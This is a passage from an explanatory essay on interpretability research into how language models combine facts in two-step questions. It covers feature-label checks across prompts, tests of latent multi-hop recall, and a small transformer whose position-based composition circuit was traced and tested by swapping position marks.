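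Feature labels also need to be checked on more than one prompt. Birardi and Paulo compared the features in their Dallas and Oakland graphs and found 119 with the same label in both, which accounted for about half of each graph's influence. Another 29 features appeared in both graphs under different labels, and 15 of these were labeled "say Austin" in the Dallas graph and "say Sacramento" in the Oakland graph. A feature that does both can't be specific to Austin. It may promote capitals in general, or whatever answer comes next, but a researcher who saw only the Dallas prompt would have had no reason to suspect this.

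Keeping combinations out of the *model's* training is an even stronger test. Nobody can do this for Dallas and Austin, which appear together in so much text. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested whether models trained from scratch could give a person's year of birth, without writing out the intermediate step, when the question identified the person only indirectly. Most stayed close to random guessing. Only the largest, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text, began to do better, and most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt contained 500 tokens of background text. A model of that size that answers a familiar two-step question correctly may well be getting help from a memorised link.

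In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), the researchers controlled which facts appeared in a model's two-step questions. They replaced the intermediate entity's vector in a two-step question with a vector for the *same* entity taken from a one-step fact. The swap shouldn't make a difference if the model represents the entity in one reusable form. They repeated the test throughout training and compared the results with accuracy on new combinations of facts. They concluded that the model learns to generalise as its representations of an entity in different contexts gradually become more similar. Before then, a model can have learned both facts and still fail to combine them, because the first step produces the entity in a form that the second step can't use.

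### A small model with a known circuit

It would help to know how a swap behaves in a model that certainly composes. In *Circuit explained*, Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026) traced a composing circuit from end to end in a tiny transformer, with two layers to read the prompt and two to write the answer. Each prompt defines its own small code. For example, A means red, B means blue, D means pink, and "B S D" gives "pink blue pink". The model then has to work out "A S B". The example shows that S gives the colour of the symbol on its right, then the left, then the right again, so the answer is "blue red blue". The model got 94% of 2,000 test prompts right, none of which repeated a full combination of symbols and rules from training.

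The circuit works with positions. Some attention heads identify which side of S each colour in the example came from, turning "pink blue pink" into "right, left, right". Others label each colour in the new question with its side, so that red is "left" and blue is "right". A final head steps through the pattern and outputs the colour whose label matches each side. A sum of associations between symbols and colours couldn't do this, because each symbol's meaning changes from prompt to prompt.

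Tang and colleagues tested the circuit by swapping the position marks of the two symbols in the question while freezing the part of the circuit that reads the pattern. As predicted, the final head's attention moved from the correct colour to the other one. Shuffling the positions at random had no such systematic effect.

The model's answers changed much less. Accuracy fell only from 94% to 76%, although the swap should have reversed the answers. Two other heads do similar work to the final one and kept supplying the original colour, and removing any single head did little harm. A modest success rate for swaps in a large model is therefore compatible with real composition, because the swap here usually failed to change the output even with the circuit mapped and the right variable exchanged.

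The model's rule is also narrower than its score on new combinations suggests. The circuit composes any symbols it is given, but only when the function symbol comes second. When the researchers moved that symbol to the front, writing "S A B" instead of "A S B", performance fell to chance.
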